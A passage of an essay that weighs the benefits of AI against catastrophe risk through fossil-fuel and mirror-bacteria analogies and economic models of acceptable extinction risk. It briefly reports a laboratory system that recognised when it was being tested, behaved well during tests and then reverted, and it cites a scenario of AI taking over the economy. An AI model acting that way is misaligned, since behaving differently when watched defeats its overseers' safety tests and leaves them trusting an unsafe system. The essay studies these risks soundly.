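Alex Epstein, an American writer who campaigns for fossil fuels, makes the best-known version of the case in his 2022 book *Fossil Future*. He accepts that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but complains that experts carefully study the side effects of fossil fuels and hardly mention what the fuels do for people. Machines do work that human muscles never could, and most of them still run on coal, oil or gas. For the billions of people who use very little energy, a tractor, a refrigerator or an incubator that stays on all night can save lives.

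Epstein goes on to argue that the benefits of fossil fuels reduce the harm from climate change. People with cheap energy can build sea walls, irrigate fields in a drought, cool their houses and move food to places where the harvest failed. He calls this climate mastery, and cites a 98 percent fall over a century in the death rate from climate-related disasters. If he is right, fossil fuels have made the climate more dangerous but people much less vulnerable to it. This is a better argument than the one about AI and safer cars, because it addresses the size of the loss.

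The figure is about right. The usual source is EM-DAT, a disaster database maintained by researchers in Belgium. It records nearly half a million deaths a year from droughts, floods, storms and similar disasters in the 1920s, and fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s, when the world had almost four times as many people. Early records are patchy and more likely to undercount deaths than overcount them, so the true fall may have been larger.

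The cause of the fall is less clear. Three famines, two in China and one in the Soviet Union, account for most of the deaths in the 1920s. Drought contributed to all three, but so did civil war, and the Soviet government had been seizing grain. Peace and better government would have saved many of those people without any extra coal.

The years since 1970 give a cleaner comparison. According to the World Meteorological Organization, weather disasters killed more than 50,000 people a year in the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s, and it attributes much of the decline to early warnings. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970, while a powerful cyclone that struck the same coast in 2020 killed fewer than 150 people in Bangladesh and India together. Bangladesh had grown richer by then, but it was still a poor country that used little energy per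 person. Forecasts, concrete shelters and volunteers with megaphones explain much of the drop in deaths. Epstein could fairly answer that satellites and concrete come from an industrial world that runs mostly on fossil fuels.

His critics' stronger reply is that disaster deaths are a small part of the harm. EM-DAT misses many deaths from heat, because heatwaves mostly kill old and sick people whose death certificates name some other cause. Joan Ballester and colleagues estimated that heat killed more than 61,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2022. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills many more, with estimates ranging from about 1 million to more than 8 million deaths a year. Even the lowest estimate is some fifty times the number of people who die in weather disasters. Cleaner engines and filters can prevent many of these deaths, as Epstein points out, but governments usually had to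 require them.

The falling death rate also doesn't isolate the effect of warming, because it compares rich people in a slightly warmer world with poor people in a cooler one. Measuring that effect requires comparing equally rich people in both worlds. By that comparison, warming could be killing many people even while total deaths fall. And the past trend doesn't show that sea walls and air conditioning will keep up with two or three degrees of warming.

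Most of the benefits Epstein praises come from energy, whatever its source. An incubator works just as well on hydroelectric power. In 2022 he could still argue, with some justification, that solar and wind power stop when the weather changes and that steel, cement and long flights are hard to manage without fossil fuels. These are good reasons against a sudden ban, above all in poor countries, where emitting one more ton may be worth thousands of dollars. But they do little to justify the ton a rich commuter emits by driving a heavier car than he needs.

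### Whether people should have stopped in 1800

Suppose that in 1800 an adviser to the British government had worked out that burning coal would one day warm the planet, and had persuaded the world to give it up. Life expectancy was then about 30 years, and about four in ten children died before the age of five. Without coal, and later oil and gas, the world might have stayed poor for centuries longer. The adviser's advice would have been terrible even though he was right about the warming. According to this objection, people who now want to stop AI may be making the same mistake, even if the danger they fear is real.

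The objection is a good one on the question of stopping, because it shows that a true warning of serious harm is not always a sufficient reason to give up a technology. Anyone who uses climate change to argue for stopping AI has to accept that, in that example, stopping at the start would have been wrong.

But the adviser's mistake doesn't show that every later ton of fossil fuel was worth burning. In 1800, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were less than a thousandth of what they are now. A ton of fuel was worth a great deal then because people had so little energy, and the alternatives were mostly wood, wind, water and animals. Weighing benefit against harm favors burning a ton for the clinic, but it can count against burning one for an empty hall.

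The judgment about 1800 also relies on hindsight. Coal did not carry a serious chance of killing everyone. If it had carried a 1-in-5 chance and people had been lucky, their descendants would now be rich and might still call the adviser foolish, even though the gamble could have been a bad one.

People could also have limited warming without giving up industrialization in 1800. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, though he expected the process to be slow and rather pleasant. Charles David Keeling began measuring the gas's buildup in the air in 1958, and in 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling its concentration would warm the world by about 3 degrees. At any of these points, people could have started to limit emissions through more research into other sources of energy, better insulation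 or a small charge on emissions. Yglesias regrets that other countries did not follow France into nuclear power in the 1970s.

Steering early can also take little effort. *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of programmers who stored years as two digits, so that computers might confuse 2000 with 1900. Anyone in 1970 could have predicted that this would eventually cause trouble, even without knowing what computers would be like in 2000. A small change of habit then would have saved a great deal of hurried rewriting in 1999. That fault was easy to foresee, but with AI, people disagree about which early precautions would turn out to be useful.

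The history after 1979 weakens the argument for waiting for evidence. The case for acting was strong by 1990, when the United Nations' climate panel issued its first report, but people have released more than half of all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since then. The 1800 example supports going ahead, watching for trouble and changing course when it appears. With fossil fuels, people did the first two reasonably well but took decades to change course. By then, large industries and millions of jobs depended on the fuel. Something similar could happen with AI if most of the economy comes to depend on it.

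### Where AI differs from fossil fuels

Scientists have measured global warming, but nobody has measured the risk of an AI catastrophe. One of Alexander's readers, Eugene Norman, objected to a climate analogy on these grounds. He wrote that present and future warming are stages of the same process, whereas today's AI may not lead to superintelligence. Alexander replied that he expected learning systems to become steadily more general and put the chance at about even, but he conceded that this was hardly a convincing argument. AI systems have become much more general since that exchange, which weakens Norman's objection. It still has some force, because a very capable system would not necessarily cause a catastrophe.

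For the same reason, AI has no counterpart to the $190. Analysts can add a pulse of carbon dioxide to a climate model and see what changes, but no model can show how much one more training run would add to the chance of disaster. The social cost of carbon may be too low or too high by a factor of five, but it is based on physics and on records of harvests, deaths and floods. Estimates of the risk from AI are based mostly on argument and expert judgment. This makes the case for caution harder to prove for AI than for emissions.

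The comparison also understates what is at stake. Most climate damage comes gradually, although some economists worry most about a small chance of extreme warming. People can usually watch the damage grow, move away from the coast, pay compensation and burn less fuel the next year, which is why a price per ton of emissions is a sensible remedy. Human extinction would leave nobody to pay compensation or be more careful next time, so a plan to go ahead and correct mistakes along the way works only if clear warnings come before the catastrophe and people act on them in time.

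Clean energy also lets people keep most of the benefits of fossil fuels. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s, and solar electricity powers a lamp just as well. It is much less clear that a safer kind of AI could provide most of the benefits people hope for from the most capable systems. If it can't, holding back means giving up more, which strengthens the enthusiast's case. Critics of AI should admit that the climate example may understate how much people would give up by being cautious.

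AI might also help to control its own risks, which can be another reason to go ahead. Coal did so only indirectly, by making people rich enough to build sea walls and, eventually, solar panels. AI systems could help directly, by looking for flaws in other systems or finding better ways to test them. But people who relied on that help would need to know that the systems providing it were trustworthy, and an AI system, unlike a coal furnace, could interfere with the tests used to measure its risks. Alexander describes a system that learned to recognize when researchers were testing it, behaved well during the tests and then went back to its old behavior. It was a toy in a laboratory and did no harm, but if a more capable system did the same, its testers might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

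## Benefits that need the dangerous technology, and risks it could remove

A benefit counts in favor of a dangerous development path only to the extent that no safer path would deliver it. For example, a surgeon may recommend an operation on a bad knee so that the patient can garden and climb stairs without pain. If six months of exercises would restore the knee almost as well, the patient could do those things without the operation. Then the only benefits that count in favor of operating are the extra mobility and the months saved.

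Take the earlier example in which doing nothing is worth 100, a catastrophe leaves 0 and success is worth 150, which made the break-even risk 33 percent. Call that the fast path, and add a safer path that is worth 140 if it succeeds and has a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. Its expected value is 0.99 × 140, or 138.6. If *p* is the risk of the fast path, that path is better only when

(1 − *p*) × 150 > 138.6,

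which means that *p* has to be below 7.6 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, the fast path has an expected value of 120. Its supporters could truthfully claim that it beats doing nothing, and they would still be recommending the worse of the two paths.

The comparison depends heavily on how much of the benefit the safer path leaves out. If the safer path were worth only 110 on success, its expected value would be 108.9, and the fast path would still have the higher expected value at a risk of up to 27 percent. Supporters of the fast path therefore need to show which benefits people would lose by taking the safer one. Critics need to show that the safer path exists and that somebody would follow it, so a plan that depends on a treaty no government will sign is a weak alternative.

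### Mirror bacteria

Biologists recently faced a choice in which they could get most of the benefits without the danger. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. Its proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, and its DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has built, would be a living cell made of the reversed forms.

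In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who had been working toward a mirror cell, and 37 colleagues argued in *Science* that nobody should build one. Their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, came with a technical report of about 300 pages.

They worried because immune systems recognize invaders largely by shape. Receptors fit particular bacterial molecules, and enzymes cut up bacterial proteins so that immune cells can learn to recognize the pieces. Much of this could fail against reversed molecules. A mirror bacterium might then multiply in a healthy person much as ordinary bacteria do in someone with a severe immune deficiency, and many animals and plants could be vulnerable too. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it, so it might spread through soil and water with few natural enemies.

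A mirror bacterium would have trouble finding food, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and scientists might be able to engineer a mirror bacterium to eat ordinary sugar. All of this is inferred from known biology, because no mirror bacterium exists to test. The scientists thought building one was at least a decade away.

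The body's enzymes have difficulty breaking down mirror molecules, so a drug made from them could last longer. The same resistance makes mirror bacteria frightening. Chemists can already make many mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, by joining reversed amino acids. Adamala and her colleagues therefore wanted work on the molecules to continue, but wanted research aimed at mirror bacteria to stop unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

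A mirror cell would mainly add a cheaper way to manufacture large mirror proteins, because bacteria in a tank could produce them in bulk. That could lower the price of some medicines. This benefit is much smaller than the benefit of mirror drugs as a whole, and it is the only part that should be weighed against the danger of the living cell.

In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, but laboratories don't have to follow its recommendations. Scientists disagree about how close to making a mirror cell research should go. A mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also bring a mirror cell closer, which makes its benefit harder to separate from the danger.

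### Which benefits need general AI

Software that looks for tumors on a scan or keeps a car in its lane doesn't need to write computer programs or run a company. The benefits that Etzioni and Zuckerberg mentioned are weak reasons to build general AI, because specialized systems could provide much of them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already helps biologists although it can do little else.

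By contrast, Amodei's hopes in *Machines of Loving Grace* depend on AI systems with the broad ability to do a scientist's whole job, from choosing a question to planning the experiments. Specialized tools might still lead human scientists to some of the same cures later, in which case the benefit of the general system is the time it saves. Other hopes, such as an economy in which machines can do nearly all work, clearly need general systems.

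A specialized system can be dangerous too. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) describes Evo 2, a biological model that the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes. As a precaution, its developers left out the viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. As they had hoped, the model was very bad at generating viruses that infect people. But they released it openly, and Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that others could quickly undo the precaution by training it further on human viruses.

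Gene therapy often uses modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, and those viruses work better if they can evade the immune system. The knowledge that would help a doctor design them could also help someone design a weapon. Nielsen concludes that a deep enough understanding of reality "is intrinsically dual use". That is persuasive for gene therapy, but benefits and dangers are sometimes easier to separate, as in mirror biology. It makes more sense to ask whether each benefit needs the dangerous technology than to give one answer for all of science.

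The economist Charles Jones of Stanford University observes that the worlds in which AI brings the greatest gains are also those in which it is most dangerous, which limits how much critics of AI can gain from this test. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out modest or powerful. Modest AI is worth 110 and carries no risk of catastrophe. Powerful AI is worth 200 if all goes well but carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, so its expected value is 140 if catastrophe is worth zero. The overall expected value is the average of 110 and 140, or 125. Multiplying the average value of success (155) by the average chance of avoiding catastrophe (85 percent) gives almost 132, which is too high because the risk falls entirely in the world with the most to lose.

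An enthusiast who combines powerful AI's cures with modest AI's safety is describing a world that neither enthusiasts nor critics expect. A critic makes the opposite mistake by combining powerful AI's 30 percent risk with modest AI's benefits. In this example, powerful AI has an expected value of 140, which is still more than 100. Giving it up would remove all of the danger but also most of the gains.

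### When the benefit is safety

Some benefits of a new technology would lower the probability of a catastrophe. These are a more direct response to warnings about its dangers than benefits such as cheaper medicine, which would not change the probability of a nuclear war. Suppose the world has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe this century from causes such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, and the technology would reduce that to 2 percent. If the technology itself has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of survival is (1 − *p*) × 0.98 with it and 0.90 without it. A person who cared only about survival should then accept any *p* below about 8 percent.

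The post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* points out that halting technology does not halt the dangers that already exist, so the choice is between one set of risks and another. It also notes that this doesn't show which set is worse. Safer alternatives matter here as much as they did in the knee example. If better vaccines and disease monitoring alone could cut the other risks from 10 percent to 4 percent, the new technology would be worth a risk of only about 2 percent.

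The most developed version of the argument that progress brings safety is a paper that its authors have rewritten several times. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote the 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* alone. In it, society divides its workers and scientists between ordinary goods and safety goods. If C is the output of ordinary goods and H the output of safety goods, the hazard rate is

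δ = δ̄ × C^ε / H^β,

where δ̄, ε and β are constants. If ε is larger than β, doubling both kinds of output makes the world more dangerous. Society must then devote a growing share of its effort to safety, and if ε is much larger than β, even that is not enough.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) replaced the safety goods with a policy that limits risky uses of technology. They also added a model with no policy, and another in which making progress is itself dangerous. The abstract of a later version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) focuses on the rate of progress that minimizes total risk, which they think is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

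### Why faster progress can lower total risk

Their simplest model contains only state risk. Each level of technology, A, has its own hazard rate, δ(A), which covers all the dangers and protections that exist at that level. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the cumulative risk, X, and the probability that humanity survives is e^(−X). One can also add up the hazard level by level:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

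Here dA/dt is the speed at which technology advances. It is in the denominator because a society that advances faster spends less time at each level of technology. If a dangerous period has a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year and lasts 40 years, it adds 0.2 to the cumulative risk, which means an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. If it lasts 20 years instead, it adds 0.1, and the chance falls to just under 10 percent.

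Halting technological progress forever is the worst choice in this model. Even a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year gives a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a thousand years, and the chance approaches certainty after that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine the world going back to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if they kept going back, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

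But speed helps only if the hazard rate eventually falls toward zero, and fast enough for the total hazard over time to be finite. If the rate stays high at every future level of technology, a catastrophe is certain, and moving faster through one period doesn't prevent it. The simple model gives no reason to expect the rate to fall. The authors admit that if progress has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding up would be "blind hope".

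### Why risk might rise and then fall

Their second model supplies a reason, which is that rich people will give up more for safety. If technology could support a consumption level of A, and policy allows a fraction *x* of it, people consume C = A × *x*. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × *x*^β.

The constant α is positive, so new technology raises the hazard unless policy responds. β is larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all its new output on safety would become safer. β is also larger than 1, so the first cuts to consumption reduce the hazard more than later ones.

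A planner picks *x* to make people as well off as possible, though she may give much less weight to later years. The satisfaction that people get from consumption is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

where γ, the utility curvature, determines how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 2, going from 1 unit of consumption to 2 adds 0.5 to their satisfaction, going from 2 to 4 adds 0.25, and going from 4 to 8 adds 0.125. However rich they become, the total never reaches 1.

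Suppose the planner considers allowing 1 percent more consumption. The gain is proportional to C^(1−γ). The hazard rate would rise by about β percent, and a catastrophe would destroy the whole value of the future, *v*, so the loss is proportional to β × δ × *v*. Once she has begun to restrict risky technology, she sets the two equal, which gives

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × *v*).

If γ is above 1, *v* eventually levels off while C keeps growing, so the hazard she tolerates keeps falling. With γ at 1.5, for instance, people who become four times as rich will accept only half as much hazard.

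In a poor society, extra consumption is worth so much that the planner restricts nothing, and the hazard rises with technology. The hazard starts to fall once people are rich enough that the planner begins restricting risky technology. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality followed the same pattern as countries developed. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard still falls, but too slowly for its total over all time to be finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a level above zero.

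Faster growth lowers the risk here because people spend less time in the dangerous years and because the richer future they expect is worth protecting more carefully today.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with γ at 1.5 and growth of 2 percent a year. They start it in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and choose the other numbers so that the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and begins to fall about 25 years from now. With these numbers, the chance of surviving from today onward is about 65 percent. The example isn't a forecast, but it shows how slowly the hazard could fall. By their formula, it eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve.

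They also calculate that a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If the leap itself carried a risk above roughly 1.1 percent, people would be safer without it. If today's hazard were ten times as high, the leap would be worth a risk of about 10 percent. The safety case for speeding up technology therefore depends heavily on how high the current hazard is.

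### Doubts about the curve

Societies seem to buy more safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the growing share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. Nielsen's example is fire, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014.

Still, a country that pays to prevent human extinction protects everyone, so most of the benefit goes to foreigners, whereas a patient who pays for a heart operation or a landlord who installs sprinklers in his own building benefits directly. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, a commentary on the 2020 version, objects that the world is unlikely to spend the right amount on a good shared this widely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion. In their equation, a planner who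 counts only a tenth of the value of the future will tolerate about ten times as much hazard at the same level of consumption.

The philosopher David Thorstad made another objection to the 2020 version. According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers the curve the best argument that today's danger is temporary, but complains that Aschenbrenner makes consumption the source of the risk, when the worst dangers probably come from new technology. The later model is better in this respect, because technology raises the hazard directly. But it assumes that β is larger than α, so that people can always buy enough safety to offset what they invent. If a future invention let a small group kill everyone cheaply, there might be no realistic amount of spending that could prevent it.

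Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum worried about the period when risk rises before it peaks. One reader in the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* noticed that faster growth appeared to raise the risk over the first hundred years in the 2020 version. Another, commenting on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggested that stagnation might be better if the risk would peak at a very high level.

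In the model, stagnation eventually ends in catastrophe, but that may take a long time. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, a stagnant world has a 90 percent chance of getting through the next century. Suppose people would have only a 14 percent chance of surviving the climb but would be perfectly safe afterwards. Anyone who mainly cares about people alive today should prefer stagnation, while someone who gives equal weight to the distant future might prefer the climb. People who agree on every number in the model could therefore still disagree about how fast to go.

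### When progress itself is the danger

*AI acceleration*, from the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, uses the 2024 paper to argue for speeding up AI. According to the article, if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years rather than twenty means less time exposed to the risk. This is true of state risk. But if each step carries a 2 percent risk regardless of speed, the ten steps carry a total risk of about 18 percent over either period.

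Trammell and Aschenbrenner's third model, which they call a model of transition risk, includes this possibility. The speed of progress now affects the hazard rate directly, through a constant ζ. Without any policy response, the cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ̄ × A^α × (dA/dt)^(ζ−1) dA.

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the risk, as in the newsletter's ten steps. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk, perhaps because people who hurry make more mistakes. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed reduces the risk by about 30 percent.

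With an optimal policy, faster progress can lower the risk even when ζ is well above 1. Once mitigation has begun, a brief acceleration lowers the risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). This generous limit depends on the assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Testing a city's wastewater for new diseases covers all of its laboratories, but protective equipment has to be bought for each one. The authors describe the model as "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk.

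Real technologies probably combine state risk and step risk. Suppose ten advances lead to safety. Waiting among today's dangers adds 0.01 to the cumulative risk each year, and each advance adds 0.0025 times the number of advances made per year. At one advance a year, the total is 0.10 from waiting plus 0.025 from the advances, or 0.125. At two a year, it falls to 0.10. At four a year, it returns to 0.125, because the faster pace adds as much risk as the shorter wait removes, compared with one a year. Risk in this example is lowest at two advances a year, so a society making four should slow down and a society making one should speed up.

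2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business executives, quotes a passage from the December 2025 version that allows for this trade-off. According to the passage, the safest rate of growth may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM nevertheless concludes that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". That doesn't follow, because the safest rate could be above zero and still be far below the current one.

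### Speeding up one technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result also concerns progress in technology as a whole, while the dispute over AI is about one technology. They show how lopsided progress can go wrong. Suppose the hazard rate is A × *x*, where *x* now falls as 1/(1 + *t*)² because protections improve on a schedule that doesn't depend on technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative risk is 2, and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If A grows as the cube of that square root, the cumulative risk is infinite, and humanity has no chance of surviving.

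AI might be a case of this kind. Nielsen fears that it will speed up the discovery of new threats more than the defenses against them, because defenses often require whole societies to coordinate, and institutions change slowly. But AI could also speed up the defenses, by designing vaccines or finding faults in software. Whether faster AI brings safety sooner depends on which effect is larger, and the model does not determine which one is.

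A company can also speed up the protections while it holds the technology back. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites a January 2026 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner for its distinction between state risk and step risk. He adds a stock of safety knowledge, which reduces the danger of every later AI system. In his scenario, full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the developer devotes all its computing power to safety research before developing the technology, the risk falls to 8 percent, provided that the research is productive enough. The scenario relies on one group's judgments, not measurements, and Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. But the scenario shows how a delay that would be dangerous in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model could make people much safer.

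Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases may reduce the risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also deny making a case against regulation, since strict rules are one of the main ways the richer societies in their model become safe. They say Andreessen might be read as opposing any sacrifice of consumption for safety, and add that nothing in their paper supports that view.

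## How much extinction risk economic growth could justify

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people buy more safety as they get richer because extra consumption is worth less to them. Charles Jones uses the same idea to work out how much extinction risk people should accept in return for economic growth.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024; earlier version 2023), Jones asks how long people should run an AI that makes everyone richer each year it runs but could also kill everyone in any of those years.

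### When to switch the AI off

Suppose people run the AI for *T* years. Consumption, meaning what the average person spends in a year on goods and services, grows at a rate *g* and reaches c = c₀ × e^(*gT*), where c₀ is consumption today. If the yearly risk of extinction is δ, the survival probability is e^(−δ*T*). To keep the model simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. The survivors then consume c every year from then on, and being dead has a value of zero. The expected value of running the AI for *T* years is therefore proportional to

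e^(−δ*T*) × u(c),

where u(c) is the satisfaction people get from a year of life at that level of consumption.

One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction *g*. If u′(c) is the satisfaction from one extra dollar, the gain is *g* × c × u′(c). The extra year also brings a chance δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c). People should keep going while the gain is larger than the loss, and stop when the two are equal. Rearranging gives Jones's rule:

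v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = *g*/δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

Economists estimate v(c) from what people pay for safety. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 less in pay for a job where the chance of dying is lower by 1 in 10,000. Together they give up $10 million, and on average one fewer of them dies. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, which is roughly the figure American agencies use. Jones spreads it over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, which gives $250,000 a year. That is about six times the $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year, so v is about 6 today.

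Suppose the AI brings growth of 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, with a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent. Then *g*/δ is 10. Since a year of life is now worth 6 years of consumption, which is less than 10, people should switch the AI on and run it until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, *g*/δ is only 5, which is less than 6, so they should never switch it on. With 10 percent growth, they should switch it on only if the yearly risk is below 10/6, or about 1.7 percent.

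How long they should run it depends on the utility curvature, γ. If c is measured in multiples of today's consumption, Jones's formula for satisfaction comes to

u(c) = 6 + (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ).

This formula adds 6 to the one in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, which makes a year of life today worth six years of consumption. When γ is 1, v(c) is 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, after consumption has grown about 55-fold. At 10 percent growth a year, that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction during that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

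When γ is 2, u(c) is 7 − 1/c, and v(c) is 7c − 1. v reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today, so people should run the AI for four and a half years and accept a 4 percent chance of extinction. When γ is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, with an extinction risk of about 2 percent.

The one-in-three result surprised Jones himself, according to *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a fellow. The gamble is less attractive than the 55-fold gain suggests. With logarithmic satisfaction, life after the 40 years is worth 10 and life today is worth 6. A two-thirds chance of 10 is worth 6.7, so the best possible plan is only 12 percent better than never starting. If the yearly risk turned out to be 1.3 percent instead of 1 percent, the same 40 years would leave people slightly worse off than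 if they had never switched the AI on.

### Why infinite wealth justifies little extra risk

When γ is 2, satisfaction equals 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich people become, so even infinite consumption would be worth only a sixth more than an ordinary American life. The earlier break-even formula, with 6 for the status quo, 7 for success and 0 for catastrophe, gives a highest acceptable risk of 1/7, or about 14 percent.

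Even that is too high, because people would keep getting richer without AI, as Jones's second model assumes. In this model, people decide once whether to adopt the AI. If they do, they face a single, immediate risk of extinction. If they don't, consumption still grows by 2 percent a year, which takes them a good part of the way to the ceiling. With his other numbers, this halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent. When γ is 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the acceptable risk is 2.6 percent.

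The table gives the highest extinction risk that Jones finds worth taking in each case. The last two columns cover the cases where AI also halves the death rate.

| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

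At γ = 2, going from 10 percent growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. Promising greater wealth therefore adds little to the case for taking the risk unless γ is close to 1. When γ is 1 or less, satisfaction has no upper limit, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists often assume a γ above 1.

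### When AI also lengthens lives

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than greater wealth does. Jones assumes that 1 percent of people die each year without AI, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. If AI cut the death rate to 0.5 percent, life expectancy would rise to 200 years, and at γ = 2 the acceptable risk with 10 percent growth would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent.

Extra money loses value as people get richer, but an extra year of life is worth having for as long as life is good. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both concern whether people are alive. His model discounts the future at a rate equal to people's impatience minus the birth rate plus the death rate. In the model, AI reduces this rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent by lowering the death rate. A benefit of $1 a year forever is worth $50 at 2 percent and about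 $67 at 1.5 percent. The longer-lived future is therefore worth about a third more, which by itself would justify an extinction risk of about 25 percent.

In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less extinction risk, but only if AI doesn't lengthen lives. When he lowers the effective discount rate from 2 to 0.55 percent, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. As the rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. The effective rate is then 0.05 percent with AI, an eleventh of the rate without it. This makes the future with AI worth about eleven times as much, so people would accept a one-in-eleven chance of reaching it.

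Much of the 91 percent comes from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and with almost no discounting the additional people account for most of the total welfare. To address this, he gives another example in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, and a planner who weighted all generations equally would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

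That is still enormous, and it depends on a doubtful baseline. Without AI, the people in Jones's model get steadily richer but never healthier. Suppose ordinary medicine would also double lifespans, but a century later than AI. Someone who discounts the future heavily might still accept a large risk to get longer lives sooner, since a century of shorter lives is a serious loss. But someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would accept almost no risk, because that loss is small compared with what extinction would destroy.

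### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask a similar question in *The Economics of p(doom)* about an AI that takes over running the economy. The term "p(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe. In the 2026 version, they compare a safe world that grows by 1.75 percent a year with one that grows much faster but may end immediately because the AI's goals conflict with human survival.

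In the paper's main example, the economy grows by 30 percent a year under AI, the discount rate is 3 percent and γ is 1.5. People should then accept an extinction risk of no more than 0.28 percent. (One sentence in the paper gives this as 0.0028 percent, but the table has 0.0028 as a fraction.) The limit rises to 45 percent if γ is 1 and falls to about one chance in 90,000 if γ is 2. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the growth in the main example would be worth having only if humanity had at least 196 years to enjoy it.

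These limits are far stricter than Jones's, even though his growth rates are lower, mainly because the two analyses differ on how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and a life at that minimum has no value in their formula. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which would mean a person could survive on roughly a dollar a year.

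On that scale, life is already within half a percent of the best it could be, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, instead of six times. If people valued life that highly, the value of a statistical life would be hundreds of millions of dollars, and they would pay far more than they do for safer cars and jobs. Using Jones's figure of six but keeping Growiec and Prettner's growth rates, discount rate and γ raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

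So two economists could agree about γ and about how much growth AI will bring, and still disagree by a factor of more than fifty about how much risk to take. Jones's figure of six has better evidence, because it comes from choices people actually make. But those choices are about their own deaths, and a person could reasonably think that the end of humanity would be worse than all of the individual deaths combined.

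### What the models leave out

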